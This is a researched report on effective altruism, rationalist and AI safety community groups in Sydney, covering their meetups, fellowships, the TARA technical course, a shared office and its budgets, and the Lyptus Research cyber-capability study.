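# Effective altruism and AI safety community groups in Sydney

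## The city group, the student clubs and the AI safety group

Sydney has a general effective altruism group, clubs at several of its universities, a group for people worried about advanced AI, and older rationalist meetups that cover some of the same subjects. Volunteers run nearly all of them. The groups are small and organise mostly on Facebook, so the public record is patchy. For some groups, it is easier to find out what they did in 2023 than whether they still meet.

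Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its supporters compare problems before choosing one, usually by asking whether other people neglect the problem, how much good a solution would do, and how much progress extra work is likely to make. *Student groups building a culture of philanthropy* (2023), a Macquarie University article about its campus clubs, gives these criteria and names causes including global poverty, animal welfare, climate change, great power rivalry and existential risks. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects, and they include pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

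AI safety is research, policy and organising meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control. People disagree about how much the term covers. ABC News (2026) reported that the international AI safety community had devoted significant work to existential risks such as rogue AI and bioweapons, while other experts wanted Australia's new AI Safety Institute to concentrate on present harms like discrimination, privacy breaches and scams. The government has given the institute a remit wide enough to cover both. The institute tests new models, helps regulators respond to risks and harms, and works on international governance.

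Some effective altruists give AI priority because they count future people when they answer the three questions. A disaster that ended humanity, or left it permanently without control of its own affairs, would hurt everyone alive and also prevent the lives that would have followed, so even a modest probability matters a great deal. For a long time very few people worked on preventing it, so an extra researcher could hope to achieve more there than in a crowded field. Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism*, the page of a London student society, lists misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend) beside pandemics as a danger to the long-term future. The weakest part of the case is probably the answer to the last question, whether work done now changes the odds. Someone who doubts that it does, or who gives more weight to people suffering today, can ask the same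 three questions and decide to fund malaria nets. The argument from neglect is also weaker now that governments run their own safety institutes.

### EA Sydney

Effective Altruism Sydney, the city group, is for anyone curious about doing good more effectively, whatever cause they favour. It runs introductory fellowships, which in EA are normally unpaid reading and discussion courses. It also helps donors choose charities and helps people who want a more useful job weigh their options and find a mentor. The group has not published figures for how many people finish a fellowship, change where they donate or change jobs.

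The easiest way into EA Sydney is its social dinner, which it has advertised for 6pm on the first Monday of each month at a burger restaurant with a two-for-one deal on meat-free meals. EA Sydney invited anyone to come, with no prior knowledge needed, and told newcomers to look for a small sign on the table. The invitation doesn't give a year, so it is poor evidence that the dinners continue.

Some events also involve a narrower group, the Sydney branch of Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. The Sydney group meets once a quarter for talks, fundraisers and socials. Giving What We Can said that Luke Freeman, its executive director at the time, ran the group. Freeman also led a joint evening that Effective Altruism Sydney and Giving What We Can Sydney advertised as an interactive talk on philanthropy. The evening was to start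 with an hour of plant-based food, after which Freeman would introduce effective giving and participants would try to improve common questions about philanthropy. It would end with questions to Freeman and an hour of socialising.

The city group, EA Sydney, has about 40 past events and no upcoming ones on its page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It has the most past events of any Sydney group on the site, narrowly ahead of the University of Sydney club. The lack of upcoming events is only weak evidence that the group is inactive, because Sydney groups tend to announce events on Facebook and copy only some of them to the Forum. However, the public listings show no EA Sydney events dated 2026.

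### The rationalist meetups

Rationalists, in this sense, are people who belong to the community around LessWrong, a website about reasoning better. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, and the site has hosted much AI safety discussion ever since. That is the main reason this report covers the Sydney meetups alongside the other groups.

The Sydney LessWrong group is the best documented of these communities. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Physical Meetup in Sydney* (2015), it had been active since January 2014 and by mid-2015 was running or joining six kinds of gathering. It held a monthly pub chat at the City of Sydney RSL club and "dojos", which were sessions for practising skills such as planning and time management, held on the same day as Melbourne's. It also took part in physical outings, quiet socials, online hangouts with other cities,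 and a national camp whose first edition sold out with 27 participants. The organisers had tried giving each pub chat a topic to attract people, but found that some stayed away because the topic didn't interest them, with finance drawing an especially small crowd, so they returned to open conversation.

The group was still going a decade later, apparently with one of the same organisers, Eliot Redelman, who posts on LessWrong as Elo. Sydney Rationality lists a dojo in its calendar for the first Sunday of nearly every month from November 2024 to August 2026. The organiser entered the later dates well in advance, so they show what was planned but don't confirm that anybody came. A separate monthly evening in Randwick, in the city's east, was themed around Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. The host, Rationality - Sydney, put usual attendance at 12 to 20 people. Online sign-ups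 suggested a much smaller turnout. By the day before the event, Eliot's *Sydney* (2025), a notice for the blog's worldwide round of meetups, had one "maybe" and no firm acceptances.

There is little evidence that the rationalists also attend the EA or AI safety groups. AI Safety Sydney and the rationalists both have pages on LessWrong, and the Randwick hosts listed futurism as one of their topics. The hosts also said that people found the evening through Facebook, LessWrong, Astral Codex Ten and Meetup, but did not mention an EA group. Some overlap in membership seems likely because these scenes are small, but nobody has published a count, and there is no record of a joint event between the rationalists and the other Sydney groups.

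### The student clubs

The University of Sydney club, EA University of Sydney, is the best documented. At its busiest, students and professionals met every week, with a speaker about every fortnight and drinks at Manning Bar in the other weeks. The club's Forum page lists about 36 past events. The latest two, both on 30 August 2023, were an online annual general meeting and a free lunch where members discussed Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence and Morality".

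Singer, an Australian philosopher, published that essay in 1972, and it remains the usual starting point for the movement's ideas about giving. Its first premise is that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. Its second is that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to help, even though their clothes will get muddy. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so a child dying far away has the same claim to help. He concluded that affluent people should give away far more than most of them do. Critics mostly attack the second premise, which seems to require people to keep giving until they are nearly as badly off as the recipients.

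At the University of New South Wales, EA UNSW based its first reading group on a newer book, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill argues that the long-term future is a key moral priority because future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive now can affect how their lives go. A student who accepts this is much closer to worrying about AI than one who has read only Singer. Members could drop in and out, and the organisers planned to continue with other books. The group probably started in 2022, when the book came out and the sign-up deadline, 16 September, fell on a Friday. It is not known how many people joined or whether the group reached a second book.

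In October 2023, Macquarie University reported that its club had around 70 members, with a smaller core who came to meetings. Its president and co-founder, Ed Chen, credited Singer as an early influence. The club was then promoting 80,000 Hours, a high-impact careers advice organisation named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The Forum page for Effective Altruism Macquarie University lists no past or future events, although the club clearly held some.

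It is hard to tell which of these clubs are active in 2026. The University of Sydney Union's page for the society, titled *Effective Altruism*, was still online in July 2026 and advertised events on careers, philosophy and productivity. That is the only 2026 evidence of any of the three clubs, and a union's web page can easily stay online after the committee that wrote it has gone. The latest evidence of the UNSW and Macquarie clubs dates from 2022 and 2023. Student clubs depend on a handful of people who graduate, so it would not be surprising if they had lapsed, but they also run on Discord and private Facebook groups, where outsiders could miss an active club.

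No Sydney campus appears to have a club devoted to AI safety. The University of Sydney has a general AI association that offers workshops, hackathons and guest lectures on AI and machine learning, according to USU's *Sydney University Artificial Intelligence Association*. Its aims include "responsible application", but the club is mainly for learning to build and use the technology. The University of Technology Sydney has a similar society, and ActivateUTS's *Artificial Intelligence Society* advertises practical projects, industry contacts and possible internships. The University of Queensland, in Brisbane, does have a dedicated club, QuASI, whose students run reading fellowships and research initiatives on AI safety and governance.

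### AI Safety Sydney and AIS ANZ

AI Safety Sydney is the off-campus group for people in the city who want to prevent existential risk from AI. Chris Leong organises it, and its founding date is not public. Leong told readers that events would generally be posted only on Facebook, which explains why the group's Forum page lists only about nine events.

From the outside, the Sydney group is difficult to distinguish from its regional parent, AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ). Leong's *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand* described the parent's purpose in almost the same words as the Sydney group's and listed Sydney and Melbourne as its local groups. The Sydney group also uses the regional mailing list.

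AI Safety Sydney's ties to effective altruism are much better documented than any link to the rationalists. Its events page listed a philanthropy evening with exactly the same hours as Freeman's joint talk, and it advertised a careers session for "EA/AI Safety folk". Leong travelled to Canberra for EAGx, the movement's regional conference, and in *Casual AI Safety Meetup* announced a dinner run with two local EA groups. The first Sydney fellowship, a seven-week programme in a rented office, also drew on EA practice. The *Sydney AI Safety Fellowship Review* says its organiser had noticed effective altruists in other cities setting up coworking spaces.

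Leong founded AIS ANZ with Yanni Kyriacos, who came from marketing. Kyriacos described its history in a 2025 funding request, which gives the starting year as 2022 in one place and 2021 in another. Until April 2024 the two ran the organisation part-time, usually for less than ten hours a week combined. During that period they tried more than 15 event formats, helped run introductory courses, held two retreats, launched chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and worked on two advocacy campaigns with the policy charity Good Ancestors. Leong then moved on to other interests, and in May 2024 Kyriacos went full-time on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund that would last until May 2025. The fund supports work on existential risk, and lists among its successes the large part it played in helping many people start in the field.

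Kyriacos argued that full-time leadership had multiplied the organisation's impact. Some of the figures support this: newsletter subscribers rose from 118 to 454 in under eleven months, a team of 12 volunteers formed, and Kyriacos held about 75 advisory calls, about 45 of them on careers. The Facebook figures support it less. The group had 294 members in the 2021 to 2023 tally and 478 when the full-time period began, so it had already grown by more than half with nobody working full-time. It then grew more slowly, passing 700 over nearly a year. None of these counts shows how many members live in Sydney or what they went on to do.

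AIS ANZ had one full-time worker and depended on one main grant. In the request, Kyriacos wrote that without new money within two months it would have to end full-time operations and become volunteer-only. The minimum request was US$121,070 for twelve months, about four-fifths of it to pay a director and the rest for marketing and events.

Yanni Kyriacos's record on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, lists US$14,901 for a technical course and US$5,167 for the shared office, but nothing for this request. The money may have come from somewhere else, since large funders do not pay through Manifund, but no announcement of a replacement grant or a new director has surfaced.

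AIS ANZ survived. Humphrey, its New Zealand manager, described the job in 2026 as part-time work, which suggests that the feared collapse into a volunteer-only group did not happen, at least not across the whole region. The one 2026 grant in Humphrey's Manifund record, US$5,000, went towards conference travel, so it does not explain how AIS ANZ pays anyone. In Sydney, the Sydney AI Safety Space hosted an evening where 26 people attended a screening of an AIS ANZ panel on a parliamentary inquiry into AI. It remains unknown whether anyone still works full-time for AIS ANZ or is paid to organise in Sydney.

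Its subject matter has meanwhile spread beyond existential risk, which Leong's pages gave as the whole purpose. The programme in AI Safety ANZ's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* covered bias detection, education and productivity as well as bioterrorism and model evaluation. Humphrey and Michael Kerrison hosted that conference for officials, business leaders and journalists as well as researchers, a broader audience than the Sydney group first set out to gather.

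## Meetups, fellowships and courses

AIS ANZ planned its activities as a route into AI safety work. Kyriacos's *Year 2 Funding Proposal* divides the route into three stages. People first hear about jobs, courses and grants through the newsletter and Facebook, then meet others at events, and then get help with whatever is stopping them from contributing. A Sydney newcomer who followed the whole route would go to a meetup, book a career call, take a fellowship or course, and finish with a project that might lead to a job. A good programmer could skip the early steps and apply directly for the course. Few people's full paths are public, however.

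### Monthly meetups

AIS ANZ meant its monthly meetups for people who wanted an in-person introduction, so newcomers only have to turn up. They can talk to people who work on AI safety or are trying to. Kyriacos put the cost of marketing, food and drink at $3,600 for nine months in six cities, or about $67 a meetup if every city met every month.

Attendance is harder to establish. In a request for office money in early 2025, Kyriacos reported "160+ attendees" at the Sydney meetups over the previous 12 months. The same request gives "160+" as the number of unique participants across five cities. Both figures can be right only if the Sydney one counts visits, including repeat visits by regulars, because 160 different people in Sydney would leave almost nobody for the other four cities. Counting visits would mean about 13 people at each meetup, which is believable, since AIS ANZ's target was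 at least ten per city. Alternatively, Kyriacos may have put the regional number in the Sydney line by mistake.

The regional totals also vary. Kyriacos gave attendance across the five cities as more than 50 a week in an application, then as more than 50 a month in the office request a few months later. By late March 2025 the number of unique participants had risen to more than 350, over nine months and six cities. At 50 visits a month, there would have been 450 visits in nine months, so at least 250 of those 350 people would have come only once. With 160 participants, the average person would have come almost three times. The first pattern suggests curious visitors and the second a group of regulars, and it is unclear from the published numbers which one Sydney had.

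The meetups were still running in 2026, with support from the Sydney AI Safety Space. The most recent recorded turnout in Sydney was 26 people at the panel screening, but that was a special event, so attendance in an ordinary month may be quite different.

### The careers conference and career calls

AIS ANZ held its first careers conference in Sydney in late 2024, with 15 speakers on technical and policy work. It sold out four and a half weeks early. Kyriacos's *Help Launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* reports that 90 people had signed up, while the later office request gives 57 attendees. If both numbers count the same kind of guest, more than a third of those who signed up did not attend. Attendees gave the conference a recommendation score of 89%.

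Kyriacos also estimated that the conference had "possibly" created more than 100 unique connections, assuming that each of 55 or more attendees met at least three new people. If 55 people each meet three others, however, there are only about 83 pairs, because each meeting involves two people. To pass 100, the average attendee would have to meet nearly four people. If the 55 excluded the 15 speakers, adding them would bring the total to 105. The gap is small, and three new people is a modest guess for a day of networking. The bigger weakness is that the estimate assumes, rather than measures, how many people each attendee met, and doesn't cover whether they spoke again.

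The estimates for other events have the same weakness. The 350 meetup participants supposedly made more than 700 connections, which would require each to meet four new people. Kyriacos estimated that the 43 attendees of the online networking sessions made 110 to 215 connections. If everyone met five others, counting each pair once gives roughly the low figure and counting it twice gives the high one.

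In a career call, the participant does some preparation and then talks with an adviser, who tries to match their skills to openings in the field and help them make a concrete plan. Kyriacos also helped people apply for grants and introduced them to possible collaborators. There were roughly 45 career calls in ten months, or about one a week, which was also the target for the following year. Kyriacos planned to check after six and twelve months how many callers had changed jobs, but has not published the results.

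For a while AIS ANZ also ran online sessions where job seekers could question hiring managers. Fourteen people attended a session with LawAI, a legal research organisation, and 31 watched the recording. The series helped one candidate reach a work trial at another organisation. Kyriacos stopped the series because AIS ANZ had too few staff to keep running it. Kyriacos now directs TARA, the technical course, and it isn't clear who gives career calls in Sydney.

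### The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship

The fellowship suits people who can spare part of a summer to work out whether and how to contribute. Leong has run it three times, in person in early 2022, then online, then in person again in early 2026.

*Sydney AI Safety Fellowship*, the first call for applications, advertised a seven-week program at a WeWork office from 10 January to 25 February. Fellows were to spend four days a week there, or three if they needed to earn money. They would get a desk, talks, social events, a free weekly lunch and a mentor, possibly a fairly junior one. Up to two people from outside Sydney could receive $1,000 towards flights and accommodation.

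Five fellows took part, and Leong accepted everyone who applied. Only one had a research project. Two others had just finished honours and were about to start PhDs, and Leong thought it would be silly to distract them with an unrelated project. Another two wanted to change careers. So most of the cohort spent the seven weeks deciding what to do next. Leong had most wanted a pair of fellows to study the AI safety community in Australia and New Zealand and find ways to improve it. Some applicants put this on their forms, but mainly because Leong had listed it as the top priority.

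Late planning probably kept the numbers down. Leong had the idea shortly before the university summer break and had to either hurry or wait a year. The Long-Term Future Fund decided on a grant very late, and Leong put off chasing it, so the advertisements were vague about how much money fellows would get. The recommended deadline was 9 December, a month before the start, and applications stayed open for one more week. Many students would already have made other plans by then. Leong also made more decisions alone than felt comfortable, sometimes messaging the advisers and going ahead six hours later without a reply.

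The fellowship began around the peak of Australia's Omicron Covid wave, and Leong spent the first few weeks in isolation while the co-organiser, James Dao, ran things in the office. New Zealanders would have had to quarantine when they returned home, and the only one who applied was going on to the United States anyway. A plan to seat working AI professionals among the fellows also failed. Nobody applied, even after Leong offered to pay the full cost of a desk instead of half, and a friend who agreed to do it as a favour stayed home to avoid infection.

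Very little is public about the online second round. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship called it "subjectively much less effective than the first" and said that several participants now work in AI safety. That outcome can't be compared with the first round's record without the size of the cohort.

For the third round, Leong and Jack Payne, a machine learning engineer, asked fellows for less time each week but more prior knowledge. Fellows met on a call beforehand, and the programme opened on 10 and 11 January 2026 with an unconference, a meeting whose participants set the agenda. They then met in person for seven weeks, until 1 March, and had three weeks of remote help with finishing their projects. Attendance was compulsory only on Saturdays, from 10am to 6pm, and fellows could also come on a weekday. The planned week included five to ten hours on a project, a two-hour discussion, an hour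 with a speaker, an hour of reading and half an hour with a mentor or research manager. With lunches and other activities, the total was 13 to 18 hours, which was much easier to combine with a job than the four days a week in 2022.

Applicants, even those who wanted to work on policy, had to understand basic machine learning, including gradient descent, the method used to adjust a model to reduce its errors. They also needed to know core AI safety ideas such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, and instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek similar things, such as resources. The organisers would consider exceptions for people willing to catch up before the start, and cared less about the safety concepts if someone had deep knowledge of a subject such as biological threats. They discouraged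 anyone who wanted to spend the whole time coding from applying.

Fellows received no stipend or accommodation. They got lunch, a desk two days a week, mentoring and computing power for experiments, and the strongest applicants might get a regional flight refunded. These terms favour people who already live in Sydney and have a job, savings or family to rely on. The third round took place in the shared office, but the organisers have not published how many fellows took part, what they worked on or what they did afterwards.

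The main evidence that the fellowship works is therefore still the first cohort. Three of its five fellows now work in AI safety. A fourth co-founded an existential risk organisation that still exists, but has since moved on. The organisers warned that this is "certainly not counterfactual impact", because some of it might have happened without the fellowship. They added that the field is much more competitive now, so the 2026 fellows may find it harder to enter.

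The warning is fair, because Leong had concluded that only people who were already serious would apply to a fellowship with such short notice and uncertain funding, and they might well have found their own way. Leong's assessment soon after the first round is more useful because it describes what changed. Leong credited the programme mostly with influencing two fellows who had been interested in AI safety but had not acted on it. They went on to speak to careers advisers, attend a conference on existential risk and apply for funding. Two others may have needed only a little encouragement. But this was the organiser's own judgement, and few fellows answered the survey Leong sent some weeks after the programme ended.

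### TARA

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a part-time course for people who can already program and want the machine learning skills that AI safety researchers use. Kyriacos and a volunteer committee based it on ARENA, a five-week full-time course in Britain. In 2024, Kyriacos had interviewed 21 promising technical people in the region, many of whom could not leave a job or family for a month overseas, and argued that a local weekend course would address five of their ten biggest obstacles.

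*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes the first round, which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a full Saturday session each week for 14 weeks. After a one-hour lecture, participants worked through coding exercises in pairs, changing partners every week, while a teaching assistant helped remotely. They also studied for an average of almost three and a half hours during the week. The first three weeks covered the foundations of neural networks. The next five covered transformers, the design behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Participants then spent three weeks on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and three on a project of their own.

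The course was free, but each participant paid a bond of A$150. Those who attended at least ten sessions and presented a project got back A$165.

The organisers had hoped for 25 participants. They chose 21 from 46 applicants without interviewing anyone, and 19 finished, a completion rate of 90% against a target of 80%. The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. The cost was low partly because the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants.

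The money came from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a selective research mentoring programme that some graduates might hope to enter next. In a comment on Kyriacos's application, Kidd praised the Australian talent pool but worried that graduates might use their new skills to make AI more capable instead of safer. Kidd also declared an unpaid advisory role with AIS ANZ.

Some of the survey results changed in *Announcing TARA*, the call for the next round. The original report gave an average recommendation score of 9.43 out of 10, but the call reported that 94% of participants would recommend the course, which is a different claim. The share of graduates who were more motivated to work in AI safety was 79% (15 of 19) in the original report and 89% in the call. Both sets of figures show that participants were happy with the course.

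Kyriacos's harder target was for more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. By the time of the first report, one participant had a place in a research programme and three had part-time roles based on their projects. After six months, 29% had won places in competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety roles, though the same person could be counted in both groups.

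The latest figure, from *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes*, is that 9 of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked (60%) secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. TARA's target was for roles alone, so this rate meets it only if fellowships are counted, and a fellowship is often another few months of training. The figure also leaves out four of the 19 graduates. If none of them succeeded, the rate falls to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether half of the first intake got jobs in the field, but the result is still good for a cheap weekend course.

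These results don't separate Sydney from Melbourne, and the number of Sydney participants is not public. At least one graduate, Zac Broeren, is known to have moved to Sydney. After a physics degree in Melbourne, Broeren finished the first TARA with a project on a chess-playing model and joined the research mentoring programme SPAR the same year, according to Broeren in *Zac Broeren*. Broeren now studies at UNSW and manages TARA's technical programme.

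In 2026 TARA expanded across the Asia-Pacific. Kyriacos wrote in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes* that the year's first round had accepted about 75 people in six cities and had nine places left, with Sydney among the cities still open. An even split would give Sydney about 14 places. The organisers listed Sydney as one of twelve possible cities for the second round and said that which ones ran would depend on demand. Broeren's mid-year results included a 90% likelihood of recommending the course. These results differ slightly from the 2025 scores, so they probably include the first 2026 intake, but they don't show how many of that intake finished or found work.

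### Measuring the difference the programmes made

TARA's organisers asked graduates how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA material alone, and the average answer was 42%. If those estimates are accurate, about eleven of the 19 graduates needed the course to finish it. However, people are bad at guessing what they would have done, especially just after a hard course they enjoyed. The question also covered only finishing the curriculum, and someone who finishes it may still not get a job, or may get one without it.

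A better test would follow the 25 people whom TARA turned down in 2025. If many of them had also found AI safety work by 2026, the course would deserve less credit for its nine successes. The comparison would be imperfect, because the organisers presumably picked the stronger applicants, but it would take little more than some emails. Nobody appears to have done it. The same comparison isn't possible for the first Sydney fellowship, because it rejected no one.

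The programmes can also count the same person more than once. Payne took TARA, joined SPAR, helped run the 2026 fellowship, and worked from the shared office before joining Lyptus Research, a new group that studies AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. TARA, SPAR and the office could each reasonably list that job as a success, so adding their totals would count it three times. If TARA counts Broeren's job among the nine fellowships and roles, its record also includes someone it trained and then hired itself.

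## The shared office and its funding

The 2026 fellowship met in a shared office, and TARA's organisers work there too. AIS ANZ opened it at the University of Sydney in March 2025 as the Sydney AI Safety Hub. Two volunteers now run its successor, the Sydney AI Safety Space, in Chippendale, an inner suburb beside the university. The office has cost more than most of the other local activities. Its organisers say it helped produce a new research organisation, which is the largest claim any Sydney group makes.

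### Why organisers wanted an office

Someone who leaves a job to try AI safety research in Sydney may have no employer, supervisor or colleagues. In the early 2025 funding request for the office, Kyriacos argued that a desk among people with the same interests would make that step easier, because newcomers would get informal mentoring and meet possible collaborators. Kyriacos hoped some of those meetings would lead to research projects and start-ups. The office was also meant to make the field look established. Journalists and politicians would have somewhere to visit, and the government, which was still discussing an AI Safety Institute, could see that Australia already had people able to do the work.

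There was some sign of demand, as AIS ANZ counted more than 150 active newsletter subscribers in New South Wales and more than 190 Sydney members in relevant online groups. The founder of Lisbon's hub described a similar pool of interested people in *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, writing that "these people were already there, they just needed somewhere to go". If the same is true of Sydney, an office is a cheap way to bring them together, though some of them might have entered the field without one.

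Ryan Kidd, who paid for TARA and the Hub's first two months, pointed to two precedents for the Hub. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, came out of a shared office in Berkeley called Constellation, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, came out of one in London. Kidd picked these examples because they succeeded, and didn't say how many shared offices had produced nothing. Berkeley and London also had many more AI researchers than Sydney.

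Kidd had other reasons to support Sydney. MATS, the mentoring programme, had accepted about 12 Australians, roughly 4% of its alumni, and they had done well. Kidd also thought Australia might help the United States and China reach agreements on AI, and that people at the Hub could support a future Australian institute. Finally, Kidd wrote that US$5,000 for two months seemed "really cheap" and expected somebody to fund the full year.

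Kidd was less sure that Sydney had enough strong researchers or new organisations to fill the office. The University of Sydney ranked 69th in the world for computer science, and Kidd knew of no dedicated AI safety group there. Canberra and Melbourne were possible alternatives because each had a relevant university lab. Kidd hoped that TARA would supply some of the people needed and urged Kyriacos to help any new projects.

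Kidd acknowledged not being a detached judge. Besides the unpaid advisory role with AIS ANZ, Kidd declared Australian citizenship, personal and professional ties to the local AI safety and EA communities, and an unpaid talk at Kyriacos's careers conference. Kidd had also spoken at the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum and at two EA conferences in Australia, with travel and accommodation paid. A donor with these ties knows the people well but may find it hard to turn them down. The sum was small, and some of Kidd's doubts were specific enough to check later.

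### From the Hub to the Space

The first grant was US$5,167, equal to two months of a US$31,002 annual package offered by the Sydney Knowledge Hub, the university's centre for turning research into businesses. The package covered eight desks, meeting rooms, a kitchen and four bookings a year of a venue for 80 to 100 people. Two AI safety organisations, Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, already worked in the building. According to Kyriacos, the centre wanted to spend about $100,000 on fitting out an empty room, and would let a committee from AIS ANZ and those two organisations decide on membership.

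Kyriacos was waiting for decisions on longer-term funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, due by 31 March, and the Future of Life Institute, due by the end of April. The Sydney AI Safety Space lists no past grants from either. Instead, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave US$38,000 around mid-June 2025, enough to pay for a year at the original price with about US$7,000 left over.

The handover probably took place between March and June 2025. Nobody has published the reason, but it was most likely a shortage of money and time. Kyriacos's full-time grant was due to end in May, and in a separate proposal that March, Kyriacos described having "limited capacity as the sole staff member". A falling-out seems unlikely, because Kyriacos is still a member of the Space.

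The Space's directors are Hunter Jay and TARA's Zac Broeren. Jay, who posts on LessWrong as HunterJay, founded the start-up Ripe Robotics and ran it from 2019 to 2024. In Capital Brief's *'Everyone dies, or worse'*, Jay put the chance of AI going "quite badly", meaning that everyone dies or something worse happens, at 20 to 30%. Good Ancestors, the policy charity, receives donations on the Space's behalf as its fiscal sponsor. Good Ancestors has a ruling that it is equivalent to an American public charity, which makes it easier for American foundations to give to it.

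The office seems to have moved to Chippendale in mid-2026. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory last updated on 30 March 2026, still listed it at the University of Sydney and mentioned a weekly meetup. By the time it held a watch party for the parliamentary inquiry, before submissions closed on 14 September, the Sydney AI Safety Space gave its address as Broad Church, 3 Little Queen Street. The directory entry may have been out of date, in which case the move came earlier. The organisers have not said publicly why they left the university.

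### Members and desks

Kyriacos set targets for the Hub's first year: at least 30 different members, 50 to 75% of desk time in use, and at least five joint projects or job changes that would not otherwise have happened. The Space took over the office but may not have adopted these targets. It had 10 members in June 2025 and 17 in April 2026, and its budget for the following year is based on having more than 20.

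The two figures measure different things, so the Space did not necessarily miss its target. The target counted everyone who joined during the year, including people who later left, while the Space reports its membership at a given moment. If turnover was high, 30 people could have joined even though the office never had more than 17 members at once. The organisers began detailed tracking only in the second quarter of 2026, so the first-year total may be impossible to reconstruct.

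Desk use looks better. Kyriacos's target would have filled four to six of the Hub's eight desks at a typical time. The Space budgets for an average of eight occupied desks but doesn't say how many are available, so the share in use is unknown. Kidd's worry that nobody would fill the room has not come true. The users include staff of Harmony Intelligence, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, as well as MATS scholars, university students, and current and former engineers from the software company Atlassian who want to change fields.

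### The 2026–27 budget

In mid-2026 the Space asked for at least US$20,000 to stay open until July 2027, and about US$86,000 to do everything it wanted.

| Item | US$ |
|---|---:|
| Office space for 12 months | 56,000 |
| Less expected member fees | −14,000 |
| Less cash in hand | −33,000 |
| Shortfall on office space | 9,000 |
| Buffer for events, insurance, amenities and sponsorship fees | 11,000 |
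| **Minimum request** | **20,000** |
| Part-time manager | 15,000 |
| Twelve microgrants | 51,840 |
| **Full programme** | **86,840** |

The rent comes to US$7,000 a year for each occupied desk. The Hub's package would have cost about US$5,200 to US$7,750 on the same basis if it had met its target for desk use, so the new office is not obviously poor value. The Space describes itself as free, but the US$14,000 in fees implies that some members pay. The organisers don't explain who pays or how much.

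It isn't known whether the Space raised the money. It was still holding events in the second half of 2026, but it could have done so even if the appeal failed, because the cash in hand would cover the rent, about US$3,500 a month after fees, for a little over nine months. In that case, the office would probably not run short until about April 2027, or somewhat earlier once insurance and events are included.

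The manager would take over some of Jay's unpaid work and keep the office clean and welcoming. The microgrants, a bigger change, would each pay A$1,000 a week for six weeks to someone starting an AI safety project. Jay argued that the Space could choose recipients well because its organisers see projects at the earliest stage and know how the applicants work, while most funders have to rely on written applications. Jay also expected the grants to make the Space better known and attract capable people.

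This argument is sensible, but the organisers would be giving money to people they sit beside and probably like, which would put a promising stranger who had never visited at a disadvantage. An outside reviewer could reduce that risk, but might also slow down the process, and speed is what makes small grants useful.

Jay named three people who might have received microgrants in the previous year: Slava Chalnev, for interpretability work that Anthropic later cited; Stephen Elliott, for research on systems of several AI agents; and Sean Peters, for a career change and early work on cyberattacks. All three did the work without a microgrant. A grant might have let them start sooner or work full-time, but these examples don't show that small grants would create projects that wouldn't otherwise exist.

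### Lyptus Research

Peters's early work became Lyptus Research, which the Space presents as its most notable result. Peters, Chalnev, Jack Payne and Jay were working independently from the office before Peters founded the group. Payne and Chalnev joined its staff, and Jay joined its board. Jay claimed only "some credit for the coming together of this specific group".

Peters had been a software engineer and team leader for 12 years, on projects including radio astronomy, cancer research and cultivated meat. Lyptus's first major study, *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, came out in April 2026 with Payne as first author. It used a method from METR to measure how well AI models can hack. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled human, test a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length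 at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

The study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* that the best models tested had a horizon of about three hours, and that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The result depended heavily on how much text a model could process on each task. When the researchers raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The researchers therefore thought they were underestimating the pace of progress.

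Joel Becker, who funded the study and has worked at METR, thought it was competent and careful and compared well with similar work by Britain's AI Security Institute. But Becker guessed that the newest models could already solve nearly all the tasks, in which case the test could not tell stronger models apart. Becker urged Lyptus to build much harder tasks.

Peters (2025) had already applied METR's method to hacking in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* by 2 July 2025, before Lyptus existed and before Becker's first grant that September. So the idea can't be credited to the office unless Peters was already working there and got it from someone there, which nobody has claimed.

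Becker's money was probably more important to Lyptus Research than its desks in the shared office. Lyptus's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* describes how the founders built on two grants from Becker, totalling US$73,000, and does not mention the office. The group still overspent, and Peters used personal savings. After the study came out, Lyptus asked for US$100,000 to keep three people employed for two months and cover back pay. Becker recommended the full amount and later another US$50,000. Lyptus has since reported to donors that this bridge funding covered the shortfall.

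The office is more likely to have brought the team together. Peters needed someone to build the testing software and manage the human experts, and Payne did both. They might have met anyway, because Payne had taken TARA and Sydney's AI safety scene is small, but working in the same room makes it easier to judge a possible colleague. Jay's account of their meeting is plausible, though Jay is a director of the Space and a board member of Lyptus and would like both to look successful. The founders could settle much of this by saying whether they knew each other before they took desks.

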